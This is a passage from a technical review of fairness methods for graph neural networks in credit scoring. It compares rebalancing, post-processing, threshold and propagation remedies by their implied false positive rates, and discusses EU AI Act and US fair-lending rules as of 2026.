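| Pokec-n | 18.5% | 19.0% (FairGP) | 3% | 30.4% | 39% |
| Pokec-z | 22.8% | 26.6% (FairINV) | 14% | 59.0% | 61% |

Compared with the rival that has the lowest false positive rate, FairGSE reduces the rate by only 3% on two of the graphs. The difference on Pokec-n is half a percentage point, while FairGP's rate has a spread of 4.1 points between runs. The reduction on Pokec-z is more convincing because it is 3.8 points and neither method's rate varied by more than a point.

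A low false positive rate can also come from predicting fewer positives. On Pokec-n, the accuracies and the 51% share of positives imply that FairGP recognised about 48% of positive cases, FairGSE about 61% and FairVGNN about 67%. FairGSE was clearly a better classifier than FairGP, since their false positive rates were similar. FairGSE's false positive rate was 12 points lower than FairVGNN's, but its true positive rate was also about 6 points lower.

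On the Credit graph, FairGSE's advantage over EDITS was mainly in fairness. Its ΔSP and ΔEO were both less than half of EDITS's, while the two methods' false positive rates differed by less than the spread between runs. FairGSE's AUC was also about 3 points higher. The tuning that only FairGSE received may account for some of the difference.

Even a perfect model would have a ΔSP of about 5 points on this graph, so FairGSE's remaining 5.1 points are not necessarily a sign of bias. Structural entropy may not be needed to get this result, because the simple penalties that Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues used also closed most of the gap on this graph without lowering balanced accuracy.

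## Rebalancing, thresholds and other remedies

FairGSE changes the weights of links between borrowers. Other remedies change the training sample, the loss, the finished predictions or the threshold. Most papers that propose these remedies don't report false positive rates, but the formula from the earlier sections gives an approximate rate when a paper reports both accuracy and F1. Repayment is the positive class unless stated otherwise.

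### Equal weight for every class and group

The Credit graph contains about 21,300 repayers in the larger age group but only about 760 defaulters in the smaller one. Rebalancing makes all four combinations of outcome and age group count equally in training. Reweighting does this by dividing each client's loss by the number of clients in the same combination, so a defaulter in the smaller group counts about 28 times as much as a repayer in the larger one. Oversampling copies clients from the smaller combinations, along with their links, until all four are the same size.

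Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing* that these two simple methods often matched or beat specialised ones such as FairGNN and NIFTY. They also warned that a model can memorise the copied or heavily weighted clients, and that giving small groups more weight leads to more false positives. They count the rare class as positive, but on the Credit graph the rare class, defaulters, is negative, so the extra errors would be false negatives, or repayers who the model predicts will default.

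FairGB adds artificial clients. It pairs each labelled client with a random partner who has the same outcome or the same age group, but not both. The artificial client's features and label are weighted averages of the pair's. If the weights are 70% and 30% and only the first client repaid, the label is 0.7. FairGB draws the artificial client's links from the two clients' neighbours in the same proportions.

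FairGB also reweights the four combinations, but by their influence on training instead of their size. It sums the magnitudes of the gradients from each combination's members and sets the combination's weight inversely proportional to that total. If the totals were 60, 20, 15 and 5, the weights would be 100 divided by each, or 1.7, 5, 6.7 and 20.

The next table compares these methods on GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN. The false positive rates are calculated and could be several points too low if runs differed.

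| Version | Credit: accuracy | Credit: ΔSP | Credit: FPR | German: ΔSP | German: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE alone | 75.8% | 15.9 | 43% | 28.2 | 62% |
| Reweighting | 75.2% | 4.6 | 42% | 4.8 | 83% |
| Oversampling | 79.1% | 3.9 | 55% | 4.0 | 95% |
| FairGB, artificial clients only | 74.5% | 6.8 | 42% | 7.1 | 82% |
| FairGB, gradient weights only | 78.2% | 5.8 | 54% | 4.1 | 81% |
| FairGB | 79.4% | 1.6 | 67% | 2.2 | 95% |

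On the Credit graph, plain reweighting cut ΔSP by 11 points with no apparent rise in false positives. FairGB had the smallest ΔSP, although it is 1.6 points in one of the paper's tables and 3.3 in another. Accuracy and F1 both rose, so Li, Dong and colleagues conclude that FairGB improves fairness on this graph without sacrificing performance. But the share of clients predicted to repay also rose, from about 73% to 87%, and balanced accuracy fell from about 69% to 63%. On the German graph, FairGB accepted nearly every bad risk.

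The gradient weights may be part of the cause. Suppose a network gives every client the same repayment score $q$. Measured just before the softmax step, each repayer's gradient pushes the score up in proportion to $1-q$, and each defaulter's pushes it down in proportion to $q$. The two totals balance only at $q = 0.78$ in ordinary training on the Credit graph, and only at 0.5 if both classes have equal weight. FairGB's gradient weights make the totals equal at every $q$, so a shared score of 0.9 is as stable as one of 0.5. This calculation leaves out the artificial clients, but it fits the table, where the gradient weights raised the false positive rate on the Credit graph and the artificial clients alone did not.

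FairGB did much better on the Bail graph, where 38% of people are in the positive class. The true positive rate rose from about 77% to 90%, while the false positive rate rose only from about 5% to 6%.

### Cost-sensitive boosting with an adversary

*FACS-GCN* (Santos, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the rare class more weight and uses an adversary to hide group membership. It trains five small networks in turn, each focusing on the people the previous ones misclassified, and adds up their outputs to make the final prediction. Users can make this boosting method cost-sensitive by setting a reward for each kind of right and wrong prediction.

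Let $r_1$ be the reward for classifying a member of class 1 correctly minus the reward for getting them wrong, and $r_2$ the same difference for class 2. If a network estimates probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two classes, its output favours class 1 when

$$r_1 p_1 > r_2 p_2.$$

If the difference in reward is twice as large for defaulters as for repayers, the network favours default whenever the probability of default is above one third. The rewards therefore act partly as a change of threshold, but they also affect which people the next network concentrates on.

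Santos and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Tagged, a social network in which the model has to identify spammers. Gender is the sensitive attribute, and spammers are the positive class.

| Version | AUC | True positive rate | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting alone | 71.8% | 31.4% | 11.6 |
| With rewards | 71.2% | 46.7% | 23.5 |
| With adversary | 68.1% | 13.9% | 6.0 |
| With both | 68.7% | 20.1% | 1.3 |

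The rewards helped the model find more spammers, but adding the adversary cut the share of spammers it found by more than half, with or without rewards. AUC fell by only 2 to 4 points, so most of the drop came from predicting fewer positives. Predictions also shifted towards the more common class on the Credit graph, but here that class is negative.

On the German and Credit graphs, the full method had a ΔEO of zero and a lower AUC. Santos and colleagues do not report accuracy, F1 or the true positive rate for those graphs, so readers cannot tell whether the model gave everyone the same prediction.

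### Changing the predictions or the data

A lender can also leave training alone and change the predictions afterwards. In *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Merchant and Castillo (2023) propose PostProcess, a simple method that changes a random fraction $\gamma$ of the protected group's negative predictions to positive. It never changes a positive prediction to negative.

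The method aims to bring the groups' error rates closer together, but it does not use the true outcomes, so its effect on those rates is partly a matter of luck. Within the protected group, it changes them as follows:

$$\text{TPR} \rightarrow \text{TPR} + \gamma(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad \text{FPR} \rightarrow \text{FPR} + \gamma(1-\text{FPR}).$$

Suppose the protected group has 750 repayers and 250 defaulters, and the model approves 600 repayers and 100 defaulters, refusing 150 of each. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the lender approves another 30 repayers and 30 defaulters, so the true positive rate rises from 80% to 84% and the false positive rate from 40% to 52%. Lowering the group's threshold would usually add fewer defaulters for the same number of approvals, because the lender would pick the refused clients with the highest scores.

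Merchant and Castillo also propose PFR-AX, which changes the features and links before training. It builds one graph that links people with similar features and another that links people of similar rank in different groups. Rank depends on a client's largest bill in the past six months for the Credit graph and on the loan amount for the German graph. PFR-AX then finds new features that keep people linked in either graph close together. It does the same for a numerical description of each person's position in the original network, and uses the result to build new links while roughly preserving each person's number of links.

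PFR-AX requires the columns of new features to be uncorrelated and of fixed length, so it cannot give everyone identical features, but a classifier trained on those features could still approve everyone. The method also treats people at the same rank as equally deserving, so the choice of ranking variable matters, and a large bill is not obviously a sign that someone will repay.

The table gives results for GraphSAGE, averaged over five runs. The PostProcess figures use the value of $\gamma$ that reduced ΔSP the most.

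| Graph | Original: AUC / ΔSP | PFR-AX: AUC / ΔSP | PostProcess: AUC / ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.8% / 4.5 | 70.8% / 2.8 | 68.0% / 1.0 |
| Credit | 73.7% / 4.5 | 74.7% / 2.7 | 72.5% / 0.2 |
| Penn94 | 83.8% / 3.8 | 80.7% / 4.7 | 83.2% / 5.2 |
| Pokec-z | 82.8% / 0.9 | 77.8% / 0.3 | 82.7% / 1.0 |

Penn94 is a network of Facebook friendships in which the model predicts a user's graduation year. Both methods helped on the two credit graphs, but PostProcess slightly widened the gap on the other two. It always adds positive predictions for the protected group, so it widens the gap if that group already receives at least as many as the other group. The effect of PFR-AX also depended on the GNN architecture. On the German graph, it raised GraphSAGE's AUC by 2 points but lowered an ordinary GCN's by 5.

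The results do not include false positive rates, or the accuracy and F1 needed to calculate them. There are signs that the rates were already high before any fairness method was applied. An ordinary GCN had a ΔSP of only 2.5 points on the Credit graph, compared with 14.6 in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Merchant and Castillo also mention that the GCN predicted default for few members of the protected group.

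### Moving the threshold

FairSIN still ranked clients reasonably well on the Credit graph, so a higher threshold could have lowered its false positive rate. For example, a model might score 800 older and 200 younger clients, of whom 780 repay and 220 default.

| Score | Older: repaid / defaulted | Younger: repaid / defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 360 / 30 | 54 / 6 |
| 0.8 | 160 / 40 | 40 / 10 |
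| 0.7 | 80 / 40 | 28 / 12 |
| 0.6 | 40 / 50 | 18 / 32 |

The AUC is 75%, but every score is above 0.5, so at that threshold the model predicts repayment for everyone. Suppose the lender decides to approve 70% of clients. It ranks them by score and finds that a threshold of 0.75 approves exactly 700. In practice, it would choose the threshold on validation data and check it on later clients.

| Rule | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | ΔSP | ΔEO |
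|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 78.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 74.8% | 78.7% | 39.1% | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| Top 70% of each age group | 74.2% | 78.3% | 40.5% | 0 | 4.6 |

The new threshold removes most of the false positives, but the model now approves 590 of the 800 older clients and 110 of the 200 younger ones, a gap of almost 19 percentage points in approval rates. The lender could not have predicted this from the zero gaps at the old threshold, so it has to measure the gaps again after every change of threshold.

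The average scores are also an unreliable guide to ΔSP. They are 0.81 for older clients and 0.76 for younger ones, a difference of 5 points, but ΔSP is zero at one threshold and 18.8 at another. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* similarly notes in a footnote that it can be impossible to derive the fairness of thresholded predictions from that of the underlying probabilities.

If the lender also wants statistical parity, it can approve the top 70% of each age group: 170 of the 200 older clients who scored 0.8, chosen at random, and 30 of the 40 younger clients who scored 0.7. The false positive rate is then 40.5%, only slightly higher than with one threshold for everyone. In this example, the lender can achieve parity with a moderate false positive rate as long as it fixes the approval rate. The rule requires each client's age group, which the law may not allow a lender to use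 in this way.

Comparing models at the same approval rate would make published results more informative. A model could no longer reduce its fairness gaps by approving more people, and differences in the false positive rate would reflect how well each model ranks borrowers.

### Ensembles, diffusion and equal averages

More recent methods mostly add new ways to make predictions stable or group averages equal. In *FairGNN-Bagging*, Valdivia, Barros and colleagues train 10 or 20 NIFTY networks, each on a copy of the graph with noise in the features and about 30% of the links removed. The networks then vote on each client's class. One version counts only the votes of the 80% of networks whose predictions change least often when the sensitive attribute is flipped.

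A network that gives everyone the same answer never changes its prediction, so this rule gives it the highest possible rank. Voting does not help if most of the networks have this fault. On the Credit graph, the selective version with 20 networks had a ΔSP of 0.8 points and an F1 of 87.57%, which varied by 0.02 points over ten runs. Approving everyone would give an F1 of 87.56%. This close match suggests that the networks approved everyone, but it does not prove it. A model with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 55% would have almost the same F1, and the paper does not report accuracy.

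The Bail graph provides further evidence because its common class is negative, so F1 falls if a model predicts that class too often. The same version of the ensemble had a higher AUC than a single NIFTY network (88.1% against 85.9%) but a lower F1 (60.8% against 64.9%). An ordinary GCN had an F1 of 83.4%. The ensemble ranked people better than the single network but probably missed more of the positive cases.

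The sheaf diffusion methods in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* target the difference between two groups' average scores. They use a vector $z$, positive for one group and negative for the other, whose dot product with the scores is proportional to this difference. The simplest method adds the term $\gamma z z^\top$ to the matrix that controls diffusion, so that each step shrinks the difference. If everyone has the same score, the difference is already zero and the term has no effect.

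Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, make the averages exactly equal. They start from APPNP, a GNN that first processes each person's features without using links and then spreads the results through the graph in ten steps. After each step, FairProp shifts every person's representation $h_v$ by the difference between the overall average and their own group's average:

$$h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar{h} - \bar{h}_{\text{group}}.$$

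Making this correction once, at the end, would shift everyone in a group by the same amount, and the smaller group would move further. A group with 9% of the clients would move 91% of the distance between the two averages. When the correction is made after every step, later steps spread it through the graph, so clients with many neighbours in the other group move less than those with few.

Two groups with equal averages can still get different predictions. If half of one group scores 0.9 and half 0.3, and everyone in the other group scores 0.6, both averages are 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves half of the first group and all of the second. Kariotakis and Konar therefore derive a bound on the gap in average predicted probabilities that also depends on how much representations vary within each group. The bound is smallest when everyone within each group has the same representation.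 In their tests on link prediction, where the model predicts which nodes are connected, a strong penalty on variation within groups brought the gap to zero but made the AUC collapse.

Without that penalty, FairProp reduced ΔSP on the Credit graph from APPNP's 3.5 points to 0.4, while accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.8%. Approving everyone would give an accuracy of about 77.9%, so FairProp must have recognised some defaulters. If 22.12% of the test clients defaulted, it recognised at least 13% of them, so its false positive rate was 87% or lower. The paper does not report F1 for this task, so a closer estimate is not possible. FairSAD, an earlier method with the same ΔSP, had an accuracy of 78.1%, only slightly higher than approving everyone would give.

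*Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) comes closer to penalising constant answers. It trains a second network to alter each person's representation by at least a set distance, and its loss includes the share of people whose predicted class stays the same afterwards. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 100%, the maximum, so minimising this term discourages constant answers. However, a figure caption describes minimising the difference between the original and altered predictions, which would reward a constant answer. Even the formula compares real people with altered copies of themselves, so it does not require the model to give any two real people different answers.

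### Limiting false positives directly

None of these methods sets a limit on the false positive rate. A direct way to do so would be to add a term to the loss that applies when labelled defaulters have too high an average repayment score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{SP} + \kappa\,\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} p_i - \tau\Big).$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled defaulters, $p_i$ is client $i$'s predicted probability of repayment, $\tau$ is the limit and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\tau = 0.6$, the penalty would apply to a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.78, but not to one that gives every defaulter 0.55, even though that model would still approve them all at a threshold of 0.5. The lender would therefore also need to check the predicted classes on validation data.

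A model can meet a limit on the false positive rate by refusing every applicant, so the limit is not enough by itself. Balanced accuracy accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues already include it in their rule for choosing an epoch.

Requiring a minimum balanced accuracy would be stricter than adding it to a combined score, because a small fairness gap could not make up for failing to recognise defaulters. One option is to keep only models that reach 90% of the best balanced accuracy, and then choose the one with the smallest gaps. In Ye and colleagues' comparison on the Credit graph, the best value was 69%, so the minimum would be 62%. The ordinary GCN, EDITS, FairGNN and FairGSE would pass, and the other five models would fail. FairGB had a balanced accuracy of about 63% on the Credit graph in the experiments by Li, Dong and colleagues,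 so it would narrowly pass. On the German graph, it reached only about 52% and would fail.

Such a rule needs enough defaulters in the validation data. With a quarter of the clients in the validation set, a false positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on the German graph and about 1 point on the Credit graph.

The final table compares the remedies. All of them also need the model's usual inputs at decision time.

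| Remedy | Additional needs at decision time | Evidence on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | None | Calculated: 42% on Credit, 83% on German |
| Oversampling | None | Calculated: 55% on Credit, 95% on German |
| FairGB | None | Calculated: 67% on Credit, 95% on German |
| Cost-sensitive boosting with an adversary | None | Not reported; the adversary more than halved the true positive rate on Tagged |
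| PostProcess | Each client's group | Not reported; cannot fall in the protected group, and rises if the method approves any more defaulters |
| PFR-AX | Groups and ranking variable, to transform the data | Not reported |
| One higher threshold | None | Fell from 100% to 39% in the worked example |
| Equal approval rates by group | Each client's group | 40.5% in the worked example |
| Ensemble of NIFTY networks | 8 to 20 trained networks | Not reported; F1 on Credit matches approving everyone |
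| Fair sheaf diffusion | Groups of the people in the graph | Calculated on German: at least 76%, except for models that rejected nearly everyone |
| FairProp | Groups of the people in the graph | Not reported; at most about 87% on Credit |
| Minimum balanced accuracy | None | Rules out constant answers whenever the minimum is above 50% |

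## Whether the benchmark findings carry over to lending

Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from the Credit and German graphs, where researchers linked clients with similar features and predicted repayment for anyone who scored above 0.5. Lenders have their own records, set thresholds to make a profit and must follow anti-discrimination law. Two studies from 2026 come closer to lending practice, although neither tests a fairness-aware GNN.

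### Loan records as a graph

*Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* uses 307,511 applications to the lender Home Credit. About 8% of the applicants defaulted, and default is the positive class. The graph joins each applicant to their earlier applications, credit bureau records, instalment payments and monthly balances.

The table compares models with and without this graph. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against the true positive rate, and a random ranking would score about 0.08, the default rate.

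| Model | AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.9% | 0.216 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 76.9% | 0.254 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.0% | 0.222 |
| GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour | 75.1% | 0.229 |
| LightGBM with that GNN's representations as extra features | 78.2% | 0.281 |

The best GNN ranked applicants less well than the boosted trees, but adding its representations to the trees' features raised their AUC by 1.3 points.

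The study reports error rates by age for GraphSAGE at a threshold of 0.5. The default rates and precision below are calculated from them.

| Age group | Default rate | Share flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 12% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 51.6% | 17% |
| Middle | 9% | 36.0% | 67.7% | 33.0% | 16% |
| Oldest | 6% | 22.5% | 54.1% | 20.6% | 14% |

Among applicants who repaid, GraphSAGE wrongly flagged the youngest 2.5 times as often as the oldest. Precision was similar in all three age groups, so by Chouldechova's formula the false positive rates had to differ. A second network, pretrained to recognise altered copies of the same applicant, had a lower AUC (68.0%) and a wider gap, with false positive rates of 71.3% for the youngest and 13.3% for the oldest.

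The 32-point difference in the share of applicants flagged is more than twice the ordinary GCN's ΔSP on the Credit graph, so a fairness method would have a larger gap to correct. If the method began to predict the same outcome for everyone, it would probably flag no one, giving a false positive rate of zero under this coding.

### The disparate-impact ratio

Lenders often express a disparity as a ratio instead of a difference. The disparate-impact ratio compares the approval rates of a disadvantaged group and a reference group:

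$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{reference group})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. If a lender approves 48% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio is 0.6 and ΔSP is 32 points. If it approves 3% and 5%, the ratio is still 0.6 but ΔSP is only 2 points.

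A lender that approves at least 80% of the disadvantaged group always passes the four-fifths rule, because it cannot approve more than 100% of the other group. If it approves everyone, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates is 1. On the Credit graph, the ordinary GCN's results imply a ratio slightly above 0.8, and FairSIN's imply one above 0.99.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) applies this ratio to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2%. None of its models uses a graph. The lender did not record ethnicity, so the study used surnames and postcodes to estimate which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group.

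| Model | Fairness method | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 73.4% | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | Reweighting | 72.3% | 0.85 |
| Boosted trees | None | 78.3% | 0.61 |
| Boosted trees | Adversary | 76.5% | 0.84 |
| Neural network | None | 79.2% | 0.58 |
| Neural network | Changing decisions near the threshold | 77.4% | 0.81 |

Reweighting raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. The other two methods each lowered AUC by 1.8 points. The preprint concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

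Its other figures make the ratios hard to trust. It lists approval rates of 11.4% for the disadvantaged group and 17.1% for everyone else, but also reports that the model approved 52.8% and 69.3%, respectively, of the applicants who would repay. Since about 85% of applicants repaid, the model must have approved at least 45% of all applicants. The reported accuracy of 78.5% is also impossible, because with those true positive rates it could not exceed 74%, even if the model refused every defaulter.

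The predicted probabilities also look poor. Their mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.162 for logistic regression, higher than the 0.129 that would result from giving everyone a default probability of 15.2%. A small loss of AUC is plausible, but the ratios may not describe approvals at all, so the study is weak evidence that lenders can reduce disparities with little loss of predictive performance.

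### Thresholds set by profit

A threshold of 0.5 suits a lender that loses no more on a default than it earns on a good loan, but real losses are larger. Meursault and colleagues give credit card loss ratios of 3 for subprime and 6 for prime, which require repayment probabilities of at least 75% and 86%.

With repayment as the positive class, let TP and FP be true and false positives as shares of all clients. If profit is measured in units of the profit on one good loan, the average profit per client is

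$$\text{TP} - r \cdot \text{FP},$$

where $r$ is the loss ratio. When $r = 1$, this equals accuracy minus the default rate, so ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by profit. At higher loss ratios, the two rankings can be very different. The next table applies the formula to Ye and colleagues' results on the Credit graph, treating the card holders as if they were applicants.

| Loss ratio | GCN: profit per 100 clients | FairGSE | FairSIN |
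|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 7.1 | −54.6 |

FairSIN is the most profitable model at a loss ratio of 1 and by far the least profitable at 6. Approving everyone loses money once the ratio exceeds 3.52, which is the number of repayers per defaulter. The differences between the GCN and FairGSE are too small to matter, given how much the GCN's false positive rate varied between runs.

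However, a lender would not keep the threshold at 0.5. Suppose a model gives nearly everyone a repayment probability close to 0.78. It approves nearly everyone at a threshold of 0.75 and refuses nearly everyone at 0.86, so the false positive rate falls from about 100% to about zero. The fairness gaps stay close to zero at both thresholds. A false positive rate near 100% on the benchmark therefore does not mean that a lender using the model would approve nearly every defaulter.

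Setting a threshold by profit also requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and GraphSAGE's scores on the Home Credit data were not. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 32% of women and 39% of men, although only about 7% of all women and 10% of all men defaulted. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, each group's average score would have matched its default rate, so at most 14% of women and 20% of men could have scored above 0.5.

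Training probably inflated the scores by giving defaulters extra weight. If it gave the two classes equal total weight, it multiplied the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) by 92/8, or 11.5. A score of 0.5 would then correspond to an 8% chance of default. A lender with a loss ratio of 6 refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 14%, so it would need a threshold of about 0.66. Fewer applicants score above 0.66 than above 0.5, so the false positive rates would be lower than those in the age table. The study does not report how much these lower rates would differ between age groups, and it leaves fairness at operational thresholds to future work.

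### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them would default. The lender's current policy refuses 300 people, including 120 of those who would default. When the lender tests a new model on its past loans, the data contain only the other 80 defaulters.

If the new model predicts repayment for 40 of those 80, its measured false positive rate is 50%. Its rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 20% (if it refuses all 120 unseen defaulters) to 80% (if it approves them all). The true rate is likely below 50% if the new model relies on the same warning signs as the old policy. It could be above 50% if loan officers refused people for reasons that the model's features do not include. If the old policy was also stricter with one group, the measured gaps between groups in true and false positive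 rates could be too large or too small.

Approval rates do not have this problem, so ΔSP and the disparate-impact ratio are the easiest measures to audit.

The lender could fill the gap in its data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it refuses 30,000 applicants a year, of whom 40% would default, a 2% sample would contain about 240 defaulters, enough to estimate the new model's false positive rate among refused applicants with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At a loss ratio of 4, the sample would cost the lender the profit on 600 good loans and leave about 240 people with debts they cannot repay.

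The Southern European preprint defines default as failing to repay within 12 months of receiving the loan, but it does not explain how refused applicants were handled. If the data include only approved applicants, the results describe people who had already passed a screening.

### What real links could add

Links based on similarity mostly repeat information already in the features, as Qian and colleagues objected. Real links can add new information. For example, if several borrowers work for the same employer and some of them start missing payments, the others may be at risk too.

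Real links can also act as a proxy for group membership. Suppose that 12% of group A and 6% of group B default, that 80% of each person's links are to their own group and 20% to the other, and that links are otherwise unrelated to repayment. On average, 10.8% of a group A member's neighbours default, compared with 7.2% for group B, whether or not the member repays. A model that penalises borrowers for their neighbours' defaults would give group A members lower repayment scores without getting any better at telling which of them will repay.

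The overall AUC could still rise, because the first group does default more often. A lender can detect this by comparing AUC within each group, with and without the links. If only the overall AUC improves, the links are mainly revealing who belongs to which group.

GraphSAGE's AUC on the Home Credit data was 74.0% overall, but between 71.9% and 73.3% within the three age groups. Some of its ability to rank applicants therefore seems to come from differences between age groups. The study does not give within-group results for the boosted trees, so readers cannot tell whether the graph increased this effect.

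The Home Credit graph probably cannot show the effects of links between people. Its edges follow database keys from an applicant to that applicant's own records, so apparently no path connects two applicants. The gain of 1.3 AUC points is evidence that a GNN can summarise a person's credit history well, but not that other people's histories help predict whether that person will repay.

### The EU's rules from December 2027

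The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. Lenders must assess a scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that replaced an older scoring model with a GNN after that date would probably lose the exemption.

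The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It also has accuracy requirements, but it does not specify whether to use statistical parity or equalised odds, or set a maximum false positive rate.

Technical standards may eventually give lenders more guidance. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. For now, a lender has to choose its own fairness metric and be ready to defend it.

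### American rules after April 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact. A lender's policy has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. For nearly 50 years, its implementing rule, Regulation B, also recognised disparate impact.

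The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that part of the regulation in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. The bureau's summary, reprinted in Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), describes the amendments as clarifying lenders' obligations under the Act. The bureau now holds that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree.

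Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The bureau's rule does not, however, alter the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026).

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's governor signed the Fair Lending Examination Act around the end of September, according to *California fair lending, condo bills force lenders to adjust* (McNamara, 2026). The act appears to be AB 801, which would require regular examinations of covered mortgage lenders for compliance with anti-discrimination laws, according to a statement by its sponsor published by the Greenlining Institute.

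Illinois law applies disparate-impact liability to loans and credit cards from 1 January 2027, as Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains. A lender's method is unlawful if it has a discriminatory effect and is not necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. It is also unlawful if another practice could serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect, according to LexBlog's *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026).

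This last condition gives lenders a reason to compare models on both disparity and error rates. On the Credit graph, a comparison using only ΔSP would favour FairSIN, which had a much smaller ΔSP than the ordinary GCN but could not help a lender avoid defaults at a threshold of 0.5. FairGSE had about a third of the GCN's ΔSP and a similar false positive rate, so it looks more like the kind of alternative that the Illinois law describes.

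### Using protected traits in training and thresholds

A lender needs to know applicants' groups to measure a fairness gap, and most fairness methods also need this information in training. The amended AI Act lets companies process special categories of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. Age and sex are not special categories, and the ordinary data protection rules cover them. A lender can use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them when it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

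Those conditions suit an audit or a single round of training better than thresholds that depend on ethnicity, because a lender using such thresholds would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity. Even where a lender is allowed to hold this information, other laws can forbid using it in decisions. For example, the EU's highest court has barred insurers from using sex to set prices.

In the United States, a lender that set separate thresholds by race or sex would be treating two applicants with the same score differently because of a protected trait. That is disparate treatment, and the bureau's retreat from disparate impact does not make it lawful. The new rule also bans or restricts special lending programmes that select customers by traits such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. These programmes had been one of the few ways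 a lender could openly consider such traits.

Age is a partial exception, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a statistically sound scoring system use it as a predictor if it does not count against elderly applicants, defined in Regulation B as those aged 62 or over. A model could use age as a feature, as models on the Credit graph commonly do. A lower threshold for applicants aged 25 or under would be legally riskier, because a 70-year-old would need a higher score than a 25-year-old to get the same loan.

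Reweighting, fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing can all use group labels only in training. This is easier to defend, since the finished model can treat applicants with the same features and links alike, but the legal position is less settled.

These legal limits make it harder for a lender to approve the same share of each age group, because doing so requires knowing every applicant's age group. That approach kept false positives moderate in the earlier worked example. Methods that need groups only in training are easier to use lawfully, but the false positive rates of several of them rose sharply on the benchmarks. A lender that chooses one of these methods would need to measure approval rates and both error rates for each group at the threshold it uses.
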